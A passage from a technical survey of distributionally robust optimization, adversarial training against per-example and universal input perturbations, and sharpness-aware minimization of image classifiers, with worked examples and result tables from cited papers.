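Simulations with p = 2, 3, 6 and ∞ matched both rates. In the first simulation, which used ten inputs, five of them relevant, the error fell like 1/n. In the second, which used two correlated inputs that violate the eigenvalue condition, it fell like n^(−1/2). Since the theorems give only upper bounds, one p could still work better than another on some datasets, and the paper leaves finding such datasets as an open problem.

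For a large enough radius δ, the best robust solution is β = 0, which ignores the inputs and so leaves the adversary nothing to exploit. The threshold for this depends on p. At p = 2, it is inversely proportional to the root mean square of the outputs. At p = ∞, the mean absolute output replaces the root mean square in the same formula. For outputs 0, 0, 0 and 2, these averages are 1 and 0.5, so the threshold with the pooled budget at p = 2 is half the threshold at p = ∞. When there are more parameters than examples, a small enough δ leads to an exact fit with the smallest possible ‖β‖*. This fit remains the solution up to the same radius for every p above 2, and typically up to a larger radius at p = 2.

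### Worst cases that become penalties

The worst-case squared error is infinite when p < 2. The adversary can move a share q of the weight by a distance of δ/q^(1/p), which uses the full budget whatever q is. The squared error then grows roughly like q × δ²/q^(2/p), which increases without limit as q shrinks.

If the loss grows no faster than a straight line, the worst-case average stays finite even at p = 1, but the adversary can still do more damage by moving a small share of the data very far. Suppose all the data sit at 0, the loss is zero out to a distance of 1 and then rises with slope 1, and δ = 0.5. Moving everything by 0.5 leaves the loss at zero. Moving a tenth of the weight by 5 gives an average loss of 0.4, and moving a hundredth by 50 gives 0.49. As the share shrinks and the distance grows, the average approaches 0.5 but never reaches it. Kuhn and colleagues prove that, for convex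 losses with bounded slope and data that may move anywhere, the worst case equals the average loss on the original data plus δ times the steepest slope of the loss.

For logistic regression with fixed labels, this adds δ‖β‖* to the average loss, so a penalty that statisticians had long used to prevent overfitting also protects against a transport adversary. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, give conditions under which the worst case for finite p is

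[(average loss)^(1/p) + Lδ]ᵖ,

where L is a constant that depends on the model and limits how fast the p-th root of the loss can grow with distance. Squared error with p = 2 and L = ‖β‖* gives the square-root Lasso again. These formulas remove the inner maximisation altogether, but the conditions matter. In the p = 1 case, the distribution that nearly attains the worst case contains a few absurdly distant points, so the formula may guard against data that could never occur. If the inputs must stay within a realistic range, it can overstate the worst case.

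### Fixing the price in advance

Neural networks rarely meet such conditions, and training has to search for the moves. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* makes the search tractable by choosing the price λ instead of the radius. With squared distance as the cost, each example's loss becomes

φ(θ; z) = sup over z′ of ℓ(θ; z′) − λ‖z′ − z‖²,

and the learner minimises the average of φ.

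Suppose the gradient of ℓ with respect to the input changes by at most L per unit of distance. The loss can then curve upwards at a rate of at most L, while the penalty curves downwards at a rate of 2λ. If λ is above L/2, the penalised loss is strongly concave, so it has a single maximum, which gradient ascent approaches quickly. In the regression example L was 2, which is why λ had to exceed 1. The training loop is the same as with PGD, except that each search starts at the example itself and the penalty replaces the hard limit on how far the example can move. The experiments used 15 ascent steps per search. Because the maximiser is unique, Danskin's theorem gives a true gradient, without the ties that can send PGD training in the wrong direction. For a non-convex network with smooth activations, the average squared gradient of the robust objective falls like 1/√T over T steps, as it does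 in ordinary training. Stopping the inner search early adds a fixed error, which grows as λ approaches the threshold. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

The user no longer sets the radius but can calculate it afterwards from the average squared distance the examples moved. In the regression example, fixing λ = 3 would give an average squared distance of 0.25, which corresponds to δ = 0.5.

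### A certificate for new data

The dual also turns the trained model into a certificate. For a bounded loss, with high probability, the expected loss is at most

λρ + (average of φ over the training data) + (a term of order 1/√n)

under every distribution within an average squared distance ρ of the true data distribution. This holds for every ρ at once. In the regression example, leaving out the last term, the certificate at λ = 3 is 3ρ + 1.5. At ρ = 0.25 it gives exactly 2.25. At ρ = 1 it gives 4.5, compared with a true worst case of 4, and at ρ = 0 it gives 1.5, compared with 1. The bound is a straight line that touches the true curve at the radius the adversary actually reached, and it loosens on either side.

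The same number also bounds the average loss in the per-example worst case, for perturbations of squared length up to ρ, because an adversary with a pooled budget could move every example by that much. It does not guarantee that any particular image is safe. The statistical term depends on the size of the model class and, as the paper acknowledges, may be too large for practical use where security matters. The plots that compare the certificate with measured worst cases omit this term.

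On MNIST, every method in the comparison reached at least 99% accuracy on clean images. A network with smooth activations and λ of about 0.37 made fewer errors under small PGD attacks than networks trained on FGSM or PGD examples. The penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so the theory did not cover the whole dataset. On a two-dimensional toy problem whose true boundary is a circle, the method produced a symmetric boundary with smooth activations and a lopsided one with ReLU.

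### Why the guarantee covers only small moves

The condition on λ excludes strong adversaries. At the maximum, the loss gradient balances the gradient of the penalty, whose length is 2λ times the distance moved. With λ above L/2, an example therefore moves less than the length of the loss gradient divided by L. If the loss gradient has length 1 and L is 1,000, the example moves less than 0.001.

The main objection in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) is that a penalty large enough to guarantee concavity keeps the moved examples so close to the originals that the robust objective turns back into the average loss. L is also very hard to find for a deep network. Even a network's maximum slope is NP-hard to compute, and loose upper bounds on it for AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, reach about a million. L describes how fast the slope can change,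 and it is generally no easier to bound.

The theory does not cover ReLU networks because their gradients are discontinuous. Replacing ReLU with a smooth alternative solves that problem but leaves the limit on distance. The original paper reports that its method becomes just another heuristic for small λ, and that it did worse than competing methods against large perturbations. The guarantee therefore covers only perturbations that are already close to harmless. Later methods are designed to keep λ small and approximate the harder inner problem in other ways.

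### Spreading each example over many positions

Sinkhorn DRO replaces the search for one worst position with an average over many. It adds an entropy term to the transport cost, which charges the adversary for concentrating an example's weight at one point. In the KL version with a fixed price λ, the supremum in the dual becomes

λs log E[exp((ℓ(z′) − λ · cost)/(λs))],

where s sets the strength of the smoothing and z′ comes from a reference distribution that the user chooses. This is the log-sum-exp formula from reweighting, applied to the possible positions of one example. As s approaches zero, it returns to the Wasserstein worst case.

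Example A from the opening section has a loss of 1 if left alone, 5 if shifted left and 1 if shifted right. Suppose each shift has a transport cost of 1, λ = 1, and the reference distribution gives the three positions equal probability. Subtracting the transport cost from the losses leaves 1, 4 and 0. The Wasserstein value is the largest of these, 4. The Sinkhorn value is 2.97 at s = 1 and 3.73 at s = 0.25.

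With squared distance and a flat reference measure, we can get the worst distribution by adding Gaussian noise of variance s/2 to each coordinate of an example, then weighting the noisy copies in proportion to exp(ℓ/(λs)). This method needs no gradient search, so it can't get stuck at a local maximum. But in an image with thousands of pixels, random noise seldom points in a direction that raises the loss much, so a small sample may contain none of the copies that dominate the weighted average.

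A small sample also biases the estimate, because the logarithm is outside the expectation. Yang and colleagues remove the logarithm as DRO does for f-divergences, by minimising over an extra number τ, but here every example needs its own τ. Their nested algorithm draws one example and a batch of positions, adjusts τ by a few gradient steps, then updates the model. It needs on the order of 1/g⁴ gradient evaluations to reduce the gradient of the objective to size g, regardless of the size of the dataset or the number of parameters. Unlike earlier convergence proofs, theirs doesn't assume that the loss is convex or bounded. It does require the gradient of the divergence's dual function to change at a limited rate. The χ² divergence meets this requirement, but the exponential in the dual of KL meets it only on a bounded range.

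They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and tested it on perturbed digits. Under the strongest FGSM perturbation, accuracy was 89.5% for Sinkhorn DRO, 73.0% for ordinary training and 55.4% for f-divergence DRO. The last figure is consistent with the idea that reweighting clean digits does little to prepare a model for altered ones. However, these tests were mild because the attacks were computed when the models were initialised and did not adapt to the trained networks. Under one PGD attack, Sinkhorn DRO's accuracy stayed at 85.39% as the permitted perturbation quadrupled, which suggests that the attack did not use the larger perturbations it was allowed.

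Other work uses the worst-case distribution itself. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, points out that the dual yields this distribution only indirectly, and so samples from it while training the model. The samples can serve as stress-test scenarios. In *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026), Cescon, Martin and Ferrari-Trecate use the reference distribution to add prior knowledge when only a few noise measurements are available. A Wasserstein adversary that starts from a few measurements has a worst case of a few points, whereas the Sinkhorn worst case can be continuous. For linear controllers with quadratic costs, their problem remains convex even with robust safety constraints.

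### Coordinating the searches

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues keep the Wasserstein penalty and improve the search. The n inner problems share a loss function and differ only in where the penalty is centred, so a good position found for one example may suit another. Independent searches don't share these positions and can waste part of the transport cost.

In a two-dimensional example, gradient ascent moves the point (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and the point (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00). The points pass each other horizontally, and the squared distances they move add up to about 36.6. Swapping their destinations leaves the losses unchanged but lowers the total to about 28.0, so the original moves were not optimal. An exact adversary's moves are cyclically monotone, meaning that no exchange of destinations among the examples reduces the total squared distance. The Monge gap measures the average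 squared distance that an optimal exchange would save, and any adversary falls short of the true maximum by at least λ times its Monge gap.

One proposed remedy, multi-start particle ascent, alternates gradient steps with reassignment, in which each example takes whichever position in the batch gives it the highest penalised loss. As the batch grows, the probability of coming close to the true maximum approaches one for any λ, although in high dimensions the batch might have to be enormous. The other remedy trains another network to move the examples. This network's output is the gradient of a convex function, so the moves are cyclically monotone.

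They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with attacks of Euclidean length up to 0.5. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Single-start ascent is the method with a fixed price, run with λ too small for its guarantee, and the corruptions are changes such as blur, noise and bad weather:

| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | Corruptions | Monge gap | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 93.12 | 0.20 | 81.92 | – | – |
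| Standard adversarial training | 90.05 | 50.26 | 79.89 | 0.0008 | 659 |
| Single-start ascent | 90.08 | 48.86 | 79.20 | 0.0008 | 1,320 |
| Sinkhorn DRO | 90.00 | 49.61 | 79.41 | 0.0014 | 6,241 |
| Unconstrained network adversary | 89.46 | 44.27 | 77.26 | 0.0033 | 11,051 |
| Multi-start ascent | 91.39 | 54.47 | 83.23 | 0.0005 | 3,612 |
| Convex-network adversary | 91.41 | 57.71 | 82.77 | 0.0000001 | 4,037 |

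The pooled penalty alone did not help here. Single-start ascent and Sinkhorn DRO were both slightly less robust than standard adversarial training and took longer. Coordinated searches raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 4 to 7 points but took about six times as long to train. They were also more accurate than ordinary training on corrupted images, while the other robust methods in the table were less accurate.

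It is less clear that wasted transport explains the difference. The gap for standard adversarial training is 0.0008, against a squared attack length of 0.25, so exchanging destinations would save very little. Another baseline, which samples from a version of the Sinkhorn worst case, had the largest gap, 0.0056, but still reached 50.37% under AutoAttack, better than single-start ascent. Reassignment also lets an example escape a poor local maximum, which can increase the loss by much more than the saved distance. This may account for most of the gain from multi-start ascent. The comparison between the two network adversaries is the best evidence that the convex structure itself helps, since the unconstrained one scored 13 points lower.

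## When the maximum can be moved inside the expectation

As the order p of a Wasserstein ball grows, the budget that all examples share turns into a separate limit on how far each one can move. At p = ∞, moving one example leaves the others as free as before, and the distribution-level worst case equals the per-example worst case:

max over Q with W∞(Q, P) ≤ ε of E_Q[ℓ(z)] = E_P[max over z′ within ε of z of ℓ(z′)].

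Here the parameters θ are fixed, z is an input with its label, and only the input can move. W∞(Q, P) is the smallest distance limit that still allows some transport plan to turn P into Q. Kuhn and colleagues prove the equality when the possible examples form a closed and bounded set, the loss is upper semicontinuous, and the average loss under P is not minus infinity. Image classifiers trained with cross-entropy normally meet these conditions, because pixel values have a fixed range and the loss changes continuously with the pixels. Kuhn and colleagues credit the result to Gao and coauthors, who proved it for discrete distributions in 2017 and later for general ones.

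### Proof for a finite dataset

Let the training examples be z₁, …, zₙ, each with weight 1/n, and let Mᵢ be the largest loss within distance ε of zᵢ.

1. Take any distribution Q in the ball. Some plan turns Pₙ into Q without moving any mass further than ε. The mass that starts at zᵢ ends at positions where the loss is at most Mᵢ, even if the plan splits it among several positions. Adding up over the examples gives E_Q[ℓ] ≤ (1/n) Σ Mᵢ.
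2. Now move each zᵢ to a position where the loss equals Mᵢ. No mass travels further than ε, so the new distribution is in the ball, and its expected loss is exactly (1/n) Σ Mᵢ.

The duality argument for Wasserstein balls gives the same answer. Let the transport cost be 0 for moves up to a distance of ε and 1 for longer moves, and give the adversary a budget of zero. The dual then has no budget term, so the penalty λ can rise without adding to the objective until no example gains by moving further than ε. Suppose an example can reach a loss of 5 within ε and a loss of 7 further away. At λ = 1, the longer move is still better for the adversary because its net value is 7 − 1 = 6. At λ = 2 or more, the best value is 5, the per-example worst case.

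### The interchange principle

Both arguments rest on a general fact about maxima and averages. Let the adversary choose a rule δ(·) that assigns a move to every example, and let g(δ, z) be the payoff from using move δ on example z. Then

max over rules δ(·) of E[g(δ(z), z)] = E[max over δ of g(δ, z)].

Yang and colleagues give a short proof, assuming that a best move exists for almost every example. No rule can do better than the best move on any example, so the left side is at most the right. The rule that picks the best move for every example attains the right side, so the two sides are equal. Yang and colleagues use this principle to derive the dual for Sinkhorn DRO, where each "move" is a distribution over new positions for one example.

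The interchange principle requires that the maximizing choice for each example can be made independently of the others. A budget shared across examples ties these choices together, but a penalty with a fixed multiplier does not. This is why the duals for reweighting and for transport both split into a separate problem for each example.

### Choosing a worst position for every possible input

Step 2 of the proof needs more care when P is continuous, because there are infinitely many inputs. An input can have several equally bad positions nearby, and if the adversary picks among them arbitrarily, the resulting rule can be so irregular that the moved data have no well-defined distribution. On a line, always taking the leftmost worst position avoids the problem. In higher dimensions, Kuhn and colleagues use a measurable selection theorem, which guarantees a well-behaved rule ψ under their conditions.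 Moving every z to ψ(z) then produces a distribution that attains the worst case exactly.

A worst position can also fail to exist. Suppose the loss equals z for z below 1 and drops to 0 at z = 1. Moving an example from 0 by at most ε = 1 can bring its loss arbitrarily close to 1, but never to 1 itself. Upper semicontinuity rules this out by requiring the loss at a jump to take the higher value. When the loss counts errors, inputs exactly on the decision boundary must therefore count as errors. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, drop the requirement by choosing a rule that moves each input to a position where the loss is within η of its upper limit, then letting η shrink to zero. The equality still holds, although there may be no single distribution that attains the worst case.

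They also identify a more basic problem, which is that the per-example worst case may have no defined average. When the loss counts errors, an attack succeeds on every input within ε of a region that the classifier gets wrong. The per-example worst case is the probability of this enlarged region. Probability theory usually works with Borel sets, which are the sets one can build from open sets by countably many unions, intersections and complements. Pydi and Jog construct a Borel region whose enlargement is not a Borel set:

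1. Take a Borel subset of a flat square whose shadow on one side of the square is not Borel. Such subsets exist.
2. Bend the square into half a cylinder of radius ε.
3. A point on the cylinder's axis is within ε of the bent set only if it lies directly opposite one of the set's points. The enlarged region therefore meets the axis in exactly the shadow, so the region cannot be Borel either.

The remedy is to extend the probabilities to a larger class of sets that includes the enlargement of every Borel region. Some earlier work used a cruder fix, counting every input whose distance from the region is at most ε, even if no point of the region is within ε of it. If the classifier is wrong for 0 < x < 1, this fix counts −ε as open to attack, although every misclassified point is more than ε away. These extra inputs have probability zero when the data have a density. The issue doesn't affect training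 on a finite dataset, but Pydi and Jog report that neglecting it led to incorrect proofs in some theoretical papers.

### Maps, random kernels and distribution balls

Papers on adversarial robustness define the adversary differently, and Pydi and Jog compare three of these definitions with the per-example worst case. In each, the adversary knows the label but cannot change it.

| Adversary | What it chooses |
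|---|---|
| Map | One new position for each input and label, within ε |
| Random kernel | A distribution of new positions for each input and label, all within ε |
| Distribution ball | A new distribution of inputs for each label, within W∞ distance ε of the original |

A map is a random kernel that sends each example to a single position, and any random kernel produces distributions inside the ball. The worst case over maps is therefore at most the worst case over random kernels, which is at most the worst case over the ball.

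A random kernel can give the adversary more options than a map without raising the maximum loss. Suppose all inputs with a certain label are at 0. A map must send them all to the same point, while a random kernel can send half of them left and half right. As with the distributions of perturbations discussed earlier, the average loss from such a split is never higher than the loss from sending every input to the side where the loss is greater. A PGD attack with a random starting point is a random kernel, and its randomness helps the search without raising the maximum.

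Pydi and Jog prove that the ball adversary matches the per-example worst case for every Borel loss. If the loss is upper semicontinuous, all three adversaries match it and an optimal map exists. When the loss counts errors, the map and ball adversaries match the per-example worst case without any continuity condition. The loss is then always 0 or 1, so a map that comes within one half of the maximum loss at every input must reach it.

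### Adversarial training as a kind of DRO

Because the equality holds for every θ, the two objectives also have the same minimisers. Adversarial training with a limit of ε per pixel is DRO over a W∞ ball of radius ε, with distance measured by the largest change to any pixel.

This ball is smaller than the phrase "distributional robustness" might suggest. Every distribution in it keeps the original class proportions and has all its inputs within ε of some training image. If even 0.1% of new images are further than ε from every training image, the distribution of new images lies outside the ball. A ball of finite order and the same radius can contain that distribution, because the adversary can move a small share of the weight much further than ε.

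The finite-order ball always contains the ∞-ball of the same radius, because an average of distances never exceeds the largest one. Its worst case is therefore at least as high. In the earlier regression example with residuals 0, 0, 0 and 2, the worst case was 2.25 at p = 2 and 1.75 at p = ∞. This comparison holds only at equal radii. Reducing the radius at p = 2 from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers that worst case to 1.69, below the ∞-ball's 1.75.

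The gap between the two worst cases depends on how evenly the loss rises. For a convex loss and data that may move anywhere, the worst case over distributions at p = 1 is the average loss plus ε times the steepest slope of the loss anywhere. A per-example adversary can add that much to the loss at an example only if the loss rises at its steepest rate across the whole distance ε. A linear loss does so at every example, so the two worst cases are equal. They differ most when the loss is flat near the data and steep far away.

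The distributional view also shows when some errors are unavoidable. Suppose one class is at 0, the other is at 1, and ε = 0.5. The adversary can move both classes to 0.5, where no classifier can tell them apart, even though the clean data are easy to separate. Pydi and Jog note that a worst-case error of zero is possible only if the two classes are at least 2ε apart.

### One perturbation for every input

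The interchange can fail when the adversary has to pick one δ without knowing which input it will be added to. The adversary can then only shift the whole distribution P by δ. Every shifted copy lies in the ∞-ball, but the ball also contains many other distributions, so the shared worst case can be strictly lower than the per-example one. In the opening table, the shared worst case was 4 and the per-example worst case was 6. The two are equal only if a single δ is worst for almost every example. Perturbations of the weights raise the same issue, since all the examples in a batch normally pass through the same weights.

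A linear classifier with two classes shows how much weaker the adversary can become when it must apply the same perturbation to every input. The classifier computes a score x · β and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Adding δ to every input changes every score by δ · β, which moves one class towards the boundary and the other away from it. If the classifier starts with no errors and the classes are equally common, a shared perturbation can cause errors on at most half the inputs, while separate perturbations can cause errors on all of them if they are large enough.

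The restriction matters less when there are more classes. If a perturbation pushes every image into the same class, and there are 200 equally common classes, only 0.5% of the images are classified correctly. Mummadi and colleagues found that a universal perturbation made an undefended network with 200 classes assign almost all images to the same wrong class, although the attack did not target a particular class. After either per-example or shared adversarial training, the errors were spread over many more classes.

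Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) explain in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* why deep networks have this weakness. The smallest perturbation that changes a prediction is perpendicular to the nearest decision boundary. A single δ can push many images across a boundary only if these perpendicular directions are related from image to image. In trained networks they are correlated, and a subspace with few dimensions captures much of the correlation. A perturbation within that subspace can therefore push many images across a boundary, including images the attacker has never seen.

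Moosavi-Dezfooli and coauthors introduced universal perturbations in 2017 and built them one image at a time. When δ does not yet change the network's prediction on an image, their method finds the smallest addition to δ that does, adds it, and trims δ to the permitted size. Shafahi and colleagues instead raise the average capped loss by gradient ascent on minibatches. They ran both methods on the same 5,000 ImageNet images for ten passes, with a limit of 10 levels per pixel. Without a perturbation, the attacked network, Inception-V1, classified 69.7% of new images correctly. The older method lowered this to 40.7% in 9,856 seconds, and gradient ascent lowered it to 19.8% in 482 seconds.

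### Universal adversarial training

An exact defence would need a new universal perturbation after every weight update, since the worst δ depends on the weights. Computing one takes many passes over many images.

Shafahi and colleagues avoid the repeated search by keeping a single perturbation throughout training and adjusting it a little with each batch:

1. Draw a batch, add the current δ to every image, and take an ordinary descent step on the weights.
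2. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to δ, using the new weights.
3. Move every pixel of δ by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, then clip it to the range from −ε to ε.

A pixel at one limit takes two updates to reach the other, so δ still depends on earlier batches even though each step is large. Every batch needs two backward passes. Another version computes both gradients in one backward pass and updates δ and the weights together, so it needs almost the same amount of computation as ordinary training.

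On CIFAR-10, the cheaper version matched the two-pass version's accuracy on clean images, but its accuracy under universal perturbations was 86.1% instead of 91.8%. The low cost also made training on ImageNet feasible. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from AlexNet with a limit of 10 levels:

| Training method | Clean | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.4 | 3.9 |
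| Universal, two passes | 49.5 | 42.0 |
| Universal, one pass | 48.4 | 28.3 |

On ImageNet, skipping the second pass lowers accuracy on perturbed images by almost 14 points, a larger drop than on CIFAR-10. Both versions lose 7 to 8 points on clean images, compared with less than 2 on CIFAR-10. A larger network, ResNet-101, reached 74.4% accuracy under universal perturbations after universal training, compared with 7.2% after ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues wrote that no existing network could resist perturbations of this size on ImageNet when they were computed separately for each image.

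Mummadi and colleagues question whether a perturbation that changes so gradually can keep up with the changing weights. If it lags behind, the network trains against an outdated attack. The accuracy under newly computed universal attacks suggests that the lag did limited harm on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet results for the version that uses less computation do not rule out the problem.

### Sharing a perturbation within small groups

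With one perturbation for each group of s examples, the objective of Mummadi and colleagues is

E over groups[max over δ of the group's average loss].

The maximum can be moved inside the average over groups, because each group has its own perturbation, but it cannot be moved inside the average within a group, where the examples share one. Since the objective is an average over groups, minibatches of whole groups can estimate it. This is the practical advantage over sharing one perturbation across the entire dataset.

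Suppose each image has a loss of 1 under either a left shift or a right shift, with equal chances, and a loss of 0 under the other. One shift for the whole population gives an average loss of 0.5. With groups of s images, the objective is 1 at s = 1, 0.64 at s = 8 and 0.55 at s = 64. Most of the drop toward 0.5 occurs by s = 8, and Mummadi and colleagues likewise found little benefit beyond s = 64 in preliminary tests. An image perturbation has thousands of adjustable pixels instead of two options, so it can fit a small group much more closely than this example suggests.

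The method computes the perturbations with PGD, averaging the gradients within each group before every step. This adds no passes through the network, and an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 189 seconds with or without sharing. Two earlier defences, which train against a growing or periodically replaced set of universal perturbations, took 3,118 and 3,840 seconds and gave less robustness at the same clean accuracy. Mummadi and colleagues suspect that networks overfit to such a set because it stays fixed while the weights change.

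They measure robustness as the smallest limit, in pixel levels out of 255, at which their attack finds a universal perturbation that causes at least 75% errors. An ordinarily trained ResNet-20 had 93.25% clean accuracy and a robustness of 14.9. They then fine-tuned it with different group sizes and limits. In the runs below, perturbed images had a weight of 0.7 in the training loss and clean images 0.3. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robustness:

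| Images per perturbation | Trained with ε = 4 | Trained with ε = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.07% / 42.1 | 78.75% / 54.0 |
| 8 | 91.29% / 30.4 | 85.70% / 45.1 |
| 64 | 92.81% / 23.9 | 89.94% / 44.1 |

At the same ε, more sharing preserves clean accuracy but gives less robustness, because the network trains against a weaker adversary. Sharing helps when ε is also raised. Groups of 64 with ε = 14 give slightly better clean accuracy and robustness than separate perturbations with ε = 4. Mummadi and colleagues estimate the overall gain in robustness at about 5 levels for the same clean accuracy. Individual results are noisy, and in another series of runs, raising ε from 10 to 14 slightly lowered the measured robustness.

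On the 200-class subset of ImageNet, groups of 32 and separate perturbations both reached a robustness of 28.9, but clean accuracy was 70.0% with groups and 66.7% with separate perturbations. For milder defences, with robustness around 20, the two methods performed nearly the same.

### Attacks fitted to each input

A model can resist shared perturbations and still fail on every example when the perturbation is chosen separately for each one. Suppose there are 100 examples and 100 permitted shifts, and each example is misclassified under exactly one shift, which is different for each example. Applying any single shift to all the examples causes 1% error, but an adversary that can choose a shift for each example causes 100%. Per-example robustness does carry over to shared perturbations, but only if training has lowered the true per-example worst case.

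The CIFAR-10 results of Shafahi and colleagues illustrate both points. The per-image attack is a 20-step PGD search with the same limit of 8 levels:

| Training method | Clean | Universal attack | Per-image attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| FGSM for each image | 91.4 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD for each image | 87.3 | 86.1 | 45.8 |
| Universal, Adam updates | 94.3 | 91.6 | 2.6 |
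| Universal, sign updates | 93.5 | 91.8 | 17.2 |

FGSM training uses a separate perturbation for each image, but the trained network still misclassifies almost half the images under a universal perturbation. FGSM's single step approximates the per-example maximum poorly, so this result is consistent with the inequality between the two worst cases. The networks in the last two rows differ only in how training updates the shared perturbation. They are almost equally robust to universal attacks, but their accuracy against per-image attacks is 2.6% and 17.2%. Robustness to a shared perturbation is therefore a poor predictor of robustness to separate ones.

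Mummadi and colleagues found a similar trade-off on street scenes, where the network labels every pixel. They tuned per-example and shared training to nearly the same performance on clean images, using ε = 8 for separate perturbations and ε = 30 for groups of five. The table gives the smallest successful perturbation that their search found, in pixel levels. In the targeted attacks, the adversary tries to make the network output the labels of a different, fixed scene:

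| Training method | Per-image, targeted | Universal, targeted | Universal, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 3 | 19.9 | 8.5 |
| Per-example | 11 | 62.5 | 25 |
| Shared | 5.9 | 111.7 | 47.8 |

Compared with per-example training, shared training nearly doubles the perturbation size that a universal attacker needs but nearly halves the size that a per-image attacker needs. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that shared training teaches the network to ignore added patterns without protecting it against erasure. In their account, a universal perturbation can only add features, because the attacker does not know what the image will contain. A perturbation fitted to one image can add false features and also erase real ones, such as the edges of a windowsill. Their evidence is a visual comparison of perturbations on one scene, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

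Universal training offers more protection when the attacker cannot inspect the network. Shafahi and colleagues computed per-image perturbations on one CIFAR-10 network and applied them to another. The universally trained network classified 90.0% of images correctly when the perturbations came from an ordinarily trained network, and 70.4% when they came from a PGD-trained one. An attacker who can train a similar substitute could do more damage, because perturbations computed on a universally trained network transferred best. They cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network to 22.0%.

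## Perturbing the weights once per batch or once per example

An adversary can perturb a network's weights instead of its inputs. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network against the small change to its weights that raises the loss most. SAM is meant to improve accuracy on new data, not to protect against an attacker. It is based on the idea that a network generalises better at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, than at a sharp one.

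The examples in a batch normally share the same perturbation of the weights. SAM's stated objective has one perturbation for the whole training set, but in practice SAM computes a new one for each batch, or for each small group within a batch. Accuracy improves as the groups get smaller, so this change appears to do more than save computation.

### How SAM trains

The objective over the whole training set is

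max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(θ + δ),

where δ is a change to all the weights at once, ‖δ‖ is its Euclidean length, and ρ is a radius that the user chooses. Each update works as follows:

1. Draw a batch and compute the gradient g of its average loss with respect to the weights.
2. Set δ = ρg/‖g‖, a step of length ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Compute the gradient of the same batch's loss at θ + δ.
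4. Go back to θ and take a descent step using the gradient from step 3.

As in adversarial training, the update treats the perturbation as a constant. When Foret and colleagues accounted for how δ changes with θ, accuracy got worse. Each SAM update needs two backward passes, so in their comparisons they let ordinary training run for up to twice as many epochs. SAM still lowered the test error of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%, and that of a ResNet-152 on ImageNet from 20.3% to 18.4%.

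### One perturbation or many, to first order

For small ρ, the loss is nearly linear in the weights, so a perturbation δ raises example i's loss by about gᵢ · δ, where gᵢ is that example's gradient. The largest increase for a perturbation of length ρ is ρ‖gᵢ‖. A shared perturbation acts on the average gradient instead, which gives two different penalties on top of the average loss:

- one perturbation for all examples adds ρ‖average of gᵢ‖;
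- a separate perturbation for each example adds ρ × average of ‖gᵢ‖.

Suppose a model has one weight, and two examples have gradients of +3 and −3. If both share a perturbation, one loss rises by as much as the other falls, so the penalty is 0. With separate perturbations, each loss rises by 3ρ, so the penalty is 3ρ.

Perturbing the weights once per group of m examples falls between these two cases. The average penalty shrinks as m grows because more of the gradients cancel within each group. In a large dataset where half the gradients are +3 and half are −3, the average penalty for random groups is 3ρ at m = 1, 1.5ρ at m = 2, 1.13ρ at m = 4 and 0.59ρ at m = 16.

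The cancellation matters most near a minimum of the average loss, where the average gradient is close to zero. The penalty for the whole dataset almost disappears there, but the per-example penalty remains as long as the examples' gradients point in different directions.

### Accuracy rises as the groups shrink

Foret and colleagues split each batch among several processors, computed a separate weight perturbation on each from its share of the examples, and averaged the resulting gradients. This replaces the single maximum for the whole batch with an average of maxima over groups of m examples, the same form as the objective for input perturbations shared within small groups. They called the average rise in loss over such groups *m-sharpness*. When they trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, smaller groups tended to give better test accuracy. The m-sharpness of a trained model was also a better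 predictor of the gap between training and test performance when m was small.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, compared several kinds of weight perturbation using batches of 128. Random perturbations and their version of the whole-dataset objective helped only slightly. Perturbations computed from the same 128 examples as the update helped much more, lowering the test error of a ResNet-18 from 4.75% to 3.94% in a run of 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10. When the perturbations were computed from too large a group of examples, the gain was only about 0.2 percentage points.

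Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, measured both accuracy and time for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. The batch size was 128 throughout. The unnormalised variant sets δ = ρg without dividing by ‖g‖, so larger gradients give longer perturbations:

| Examples per perturbation | Accuracy, standard SAM | Accuracy, unnormalised | Seconds per epoch, standard |
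|---|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | 78.15% | 78.63% | not reported |
| 128 | 78.90% | 78.94% | 13.6 |
| 64 | 79.35% | 79.16% | 26.4 |
| 32 | 80.02% | 80.02% | 49.9 |
| 16 | 80.47% | 80.46% | 92.2 |
| 8 | 80.72% | 80.66% | 175.5 |

Ordinary training reached 78.91% with twice as many epochs. For this network, SAM with one perturbation per batch did no better than that, and the whole-dataset version did slightly worse. Using one perturbation per group of eight examples gained 1.8 points over using one per batch but took 13 times as long.

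Sharing each weight perturbation across more examples lowers accuracy, whereas sharing input perturbations preserved accuracy on clean images. The results differ because weight perturbations act as a regulariser and do not train the network to resist altered images.

### Explanations that failed

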